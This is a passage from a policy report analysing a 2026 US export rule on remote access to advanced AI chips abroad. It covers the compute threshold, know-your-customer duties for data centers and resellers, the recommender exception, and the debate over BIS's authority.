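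The rule applies only when there is an export or a transfer between parties abroad, so it appears to leave out chips that never left the United States. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 GPUs in Texas would not trigger it, while the same rental in Norway would, even if an American company runs the site.

The rule separately covers five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sending advanced chips to these countries, or transferring them within one, requires a license whatever their use. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt, but the supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination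 that requires a license, with an exception for preapproved companies.

If Megaspeed had sold its servers in place to another tenant in Malaysia after November 19, the sale would have needed a license unless the buyer was American. BIS would have had a record of a transaction that, in early 2026, only the buyer and seller needed to know about.

### Counting to 12 million

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

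990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

In 8-bit arithmetic the chip is twice as fast and the numbers are half as long, so the result is the same. The threshold therefore corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

TechCrunch gives a figure of about 750 H100s or H200s, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. The two chips count the same because the H200 has more memory but is no faster.

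A B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. About 333 of them reach the threshold, or 42 servers with eight GPUs each. The cluster that Spring rented from Nscale in Norway comes to:

2,304 × 36,000 ≈ 83 million

The next table repeats this calculation for other hardware. For the GB200, it uses the 8-bit speed shown on CoreWeave's dashboard, 5,000 trillion operations per second.

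| Hardware | Aggregate TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Four racks of 72 GB200 GPUs | 11.5 million | Just below |
| The contractor's 2,000 H100s | 32 million | 2.6 times |
| Spring's 2,304 B200s | 83 million | 6.9 times |
| Datasection's first 5,000 B200s | 180 million | 15 times |

A fifth GB200 rack would put the cluster in the first row over the limit. Each generation of chips needs less power to reach the threshold. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 760 H100s draw about 1 megawatt, while 333 B200s draw about 0.6. A host that used 1 megawatt as its warning level would miss some tenants with newer machines.

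TPP measures speed, and the threshold contains no measure of time. A Chinese company that rented 10,000 H100s for two days would be far above the limit, though at 35 percent of peak speed it could perform only about 6 × 10^23 operations. A company that stayed just under the limit could perform 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second at peak. At the same efficiency, it would take about 440 days to reach the European Union's training threshold:

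7.5 × 10^17 × 0.35 × 3.8 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 10^25 operations

The limit is therefore strict for training a frontier model and looser for refining an existing model or serving one to users.

It's less clear whether an operator has to count each restricted company's access separately or add it all up across a site. Katten describes the threshold as applying to a single company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a site, which suggests a combined total. If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 500 H100s in the same building, each has about 8 million TPP and together they have about 16 million. A careful operator would use the combined figure until BIS clarifies this.

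The rule also combines capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that moves customers' jobs between Norway and Iceland would probably have to count the two sites' capacity together. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest.

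### What counts as knowledge

Export law defines "knowledge" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it includes awareness that something is highly probable. US authorities can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more, so a supplier that has never heard of a data center's customers may still have "knowledge" of them.

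Suppose a server maker gets an order for 2,000 B200s from a Singapore company founded four months ago. The buyer wants delivery to Thailand, its engineers use email addresses at a Chinese cloud company, and it won't discuss its customers. Even if nobody told the server maker that a Chinese company would use the chips, BIS would have a good argument that the server maker knew. If the buyer had instead supplied a customer list, and the server maker had checked each customer's owners and found nothing suspicious, a false entry on the list would not by itself give the server maker knowledge.

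BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data center's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control its customers. These checks go beyond the license test. A French startup that is 30 percent owned by a Chinese investor is still headquartered in France, but the records should mention the investor.

If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. If it goes ahead without doing so, WilmerHale writes, BIS presumes that it knew of a violation. Without this presumption, suppliers could more easily sell to data centers that hide their customers, because they could truthfully say they didn't know who the customers were. An honest operator bound by confidentiality clauses will trigger the same warning. It might resolve it by getting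 its customers' consent or by letting an outside law firm examine the customer list and report only on ownership.

A supplier that goes ahead without a license must tell the buyer that a later change to a restricted use would need one, and must tell it to follow BIS's KYC guidance. These notices make it harder for the buyer to claim later that it didn't know about the rule.

US export rules generally require companies to keep their records for five years. A neocloud may therefore still have the record of an ownership check long after it has deleted its GPU readings.

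### A landlord that owns no chips

A Malaysian host that leases 5 megawatts to a neocloud, for example, can estimate from the power contract that the hall has room for about 3,600 H100s, or 57 million TPP, which is almost five times the threshold. But it doesn't know how much of that capacity goes to Chinese companies.

WilmerHale reads the rule as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including a data center operator that had no part in importing it. A host could reply that its tenant owns and controls the servers and decides who uses them, and that the host has transferred nothing. The tenant is the more natural party to seek a license, but BIS could disagree based on the word "operator". A cautious host will ask the tenant for a written statement about its users and a promise to report changes.

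The host could hardly check the answer from its meters or door log. DayOne ended its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit after the US put the unit on a public list, and it did not need to know who the unit's customers were to do so.

### A bare-metal lessor

A lessor can calculate its side of the threshold almost exactly from its rental records. It should also know whether its sites count as linked, since it configures the networks between them.

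A lessor can miss a change in a customer's ownership. Suppose a lessor in Norway rents 100 servers with 800 H100s (about 12.7 million TPP) to a Singapore software company whose owners live in Singapore. The rental needs no license. In June, a company based in Shenzhen buys the customer. The rental now needs a license, but the same engineers keep running the same programs on the same servers, and the management controller's readings don't change.

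A check at sign-up isn't enough for a three-year rental, because the lessor would learn of the purchase only if the customer reported it, the press covered it or the lessor checked the company register again.

### A neocloud and the model's owner

The contractor that trained a model for an insurer on 2,000 H100s would be a hard case for a neocloud if the cluster were in Norway and the insurer were Chinese. The neocloud would check the contractor, find a European company with European owners, and record no concerns, even though the run was for a Chinese company and used 2.6 times the threshold.

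The stray clues in the neocloud's records now matter legally. If a tenant's engineer tells support that a client in Shanghai is waiting for the model, the neocloud may have become aware of a high probability that it is serving a restricted company, and it takes a risk by ignoring the message.

The simplest precaution is to ask each large customer who the work is for and who will receive the model. Here the rule comes close to requiring a provider to identify a run's sponsor, but only for runs above the threshold, only outside the United States, and only to find out whether the sponsor comes from a restricted country. A neocloud that established that the insurer was Italian could stop there without recording its name, although most compliance departments would want the name as evidence.

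It is also unclear how to count a shared service. An AI developer might run a chatbot on 20,000 GPUs in Finland and sell access to thousands of businesses, a few of them Chinese. Those few may use the equivalent of 50 GPUs or 1,000, and their share changes every minute. The developer would need a way to convert usage into TPP, but the published threshold describes only hardware.

### An intermediary

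NowNaw, the Tokyo reseller between Datasection and its customer, had the most complete file on that customer but apparently owned none of the chips. The license requirement falls mainly on the party that sells, transfers or controls the hardware, so a reseller like NowNaw might never apply for a license. It could still be penalized for helping someone else break the rule.

Datasection's larger problem is that its suppliers need its information. Its chief executive could decline to tell a reporter whether the customer was Tencent, but he can't give that answer to a server supplier that must decide whether it can lawfully ship. If NowNaw refused to identify its customer, both Datasection and its supplier would have an unresolved warning sign.

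The intermediary's customer may be another reseller, which supplies a contractor working for someone else. Each company can question only its own customer, and one false answer is enough to mislead everyone above it. BIS would then have to show that someone in the chain had ignored warning signs.

A restricted company could also stay below the threshold by renting from several operators. If it rented 700 H100s at each of five unconnected sites, each operator would see about 11 million TPP and need no license, though the total would be about 55 million. If the company then trained one model across all five, the sites might count as linked, but the tenant would have linked them, over connections that may look like ordinary internet traffic to each operator. The published summaries of the rule don't describe operators pooling their records, which Seferis and Fist propose.

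### ByteDance and the recommender exception

The rule excludes computing power used for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. According to WilmerHale, the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. Anything that generates new content does not qualify. The operator or supplier relying on the exception has to report the arrangement to BIS. BIS explains how to do this on its website and warns that the instructions may change.

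The exception matters to Nscale because ByteDance's best-known product, TikTok, is built around recommendations. If Spring used all 2,304 GPUs to rank videos, Nscale could report this and keep serving Spring without a license. If Spring also trained a chatbot on some of them, Nscale would need to get a license for the service or end it by February.

To check Spring's account, Nscale would want to know what kind of model was running. Telling training from inference doesn't help, since recommender systems need both. Hardware readings might give a hint, but hardly proof. Without inspecting the code, Nscale could probably get no more than a signed declaration from Spring, plus job logs if Nscale manages the cluster. The rule is unusual because two customers with the same owner, chips and power readings can have different legal positions depending on what their models produce.

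### How renting chips became an export question

BIS previously took the opposite view of cloud computing, advising that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider ships nothing to the user, as quoted by WilmerHale. In October 2023, BIS extended its chip controls to exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that the wording didn't expressly cover someone who only rented time on the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

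That same month, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for companies that supply computing power. Providers would verify the identity of customers who used enough to train a frontier model, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. The proposal concerned developers of powerful models in any country, whereas the 2026 rule concerns companies from particular countries.

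In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The department doesn't appear to have finalized the proposal, and the reporting requirement lost its basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The proposal would have covered a Chinese company renting GPUs in Texas, a case the 2026 rule appears to leave out.

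The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country group. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and published a list of warning signs for chip sellers. One was a data center that couldn't show it had the power, cooling and space to run the chips it had ordered. A colocation host's lease and power contract are good evidence of that capacity, so the list gave suppliers a reason to ask for them.

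In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on selling chips such as the H200 to China, with conditions that included checks on remote users. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must describe how the buyer prevents unauthorized remote access and list intended remote users in countries including China, Belarus and Cuba. For most of 2026, an exporter selling H200s to a Chinese cloud company therefore had a clearer duty to name remote users than one selling to a Malaysian cloud company with Chinese customers.

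### Whether some rentals were already illegal

BIS now says that some remote-access deals already needed a license. According to WilmerHale, BIS reads an older section of the regulations as applying whenever a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

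Datasection's site near Osaka, where Tencent was reportedly the only customer, would fit that description. Datasection has said that the Commerce Department approved its use of the chips, and a written approval would be a strong defense. Whether Spring was the primary user at Glomfjord depends on how much other computing was done there.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable, and the history supports that view. BIS had advised that computing services were not exports, and the October 2023 wording was ambiguous. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) also told genuine data center operators that, until further notice, they didn't have to stop using their chips. But this assurance covered only operators otherwise complying with the regulations, so BIS can argue that the assurance never protected anyone who had needed a license and lacked one.

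### Doubts about BIS's authority

WilmerHale doubts that current law lets BIS impose every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud access but has not become law. That support suggests the agency once thought it needed the extra authority.

The government's position is probably strongest for new sales. A license requirement for shipping a chip to Norway is an ordinary export control, even if the reason is the identity of a remote user. The position is weaker for chips that have been in Norway since 2025, because the chips stay in place when the customer changes. BIS addresses this by treating the change of use as a transfer. WilmerHale also notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition a license for an existing service would lift.

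A legal challenge might not come soon, partly because Congress exempted export control decisions from most ordinary court review. BIS has also warned existing data centers that they could "face future export restrictions" if they continue without a license, a threat that doesn't depend on winning such a case. A neocloud that has to buy new Nvidia chips every two or three years would find that hard to ignore, even if its lawyers doubted BIS's authority.

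### The arguments for and against

BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already couldn't buy these chips without a license, and a model trained on them in Malaysia is as useful to that company as one trained in Shenzhen. BIS lists the dangers as help with weapons development, cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation. It writes "super intelligence" or SI instead of AI because a recent executive order adopted the term.

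A chip in Norway isn't equivalent to a chip in Shenzhen, because the operator in Norway can cut off the customer and keep records that a government might later obtain. If Chinese developers lose access to foreign data centers, they will probably rely more on chips made in China, whose use US investigators can't see. How far this weakens the case for the rule depends on how many good chips China can make, which the rule's supporters and critics would estimate differently.

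The low threshold is also contested. According to WilmerHale, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a license as a low-volume order, so the new rule is likely to affect more companies. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. BIS would presumably reply that the rule is also meant to restrict running advanced models, and that 750 H100s are plenty for that.

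The rule also burdens companies with no Chinese customers. A data center in Portugal that serves only local hospitals may have to show its chip supplier that it has no other customers, and hospitals don't usually expect a server maker in Taiwan to learn their names. More people will see customer names, even if almost none of those names matter to BIS.

Federal agencies seem to have disagreed about the rule. In its press release, BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of a split between agencies. If BIS staff had doubts about the rule, they may grant licenses more readily or take longer to clarify unclear provisions.

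### Malaysia's disclosure plan

BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip controls and other measures. In November 2026 the trade minister of Malaysia, where Megaspeed had its largest known sites, said that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

The number of chips a company reports and the power its hall draws are much more useful together. Suppose a company reports importing 5,000 H100s, which would draw about 7 megawatts when running. If its hall draws 2 megawatts six months later, the government has a good reason to send an inspector.

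The import papers and the meter data usually belong to different companies. If Malaysia requires reports only from building owners, they will have to get GPU counts from their tenants, and a tenant that has diverted its chips has an incentive to misreport them. The government could instead compare customs records with meter data itself, but it would still need to match each shipment with a building, which is difficult when a tenant rents several halls or moves servers between them.

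A full set of such reports would help detect chips that had left Malaysia. The minister's announcement, as reported, doesn't mention customers, so a Chinese company using the chips remotely would not appear in the reports. A hall with 5,000 working H100s would pass the check, and the government would have to ask the neocloud who was using them.
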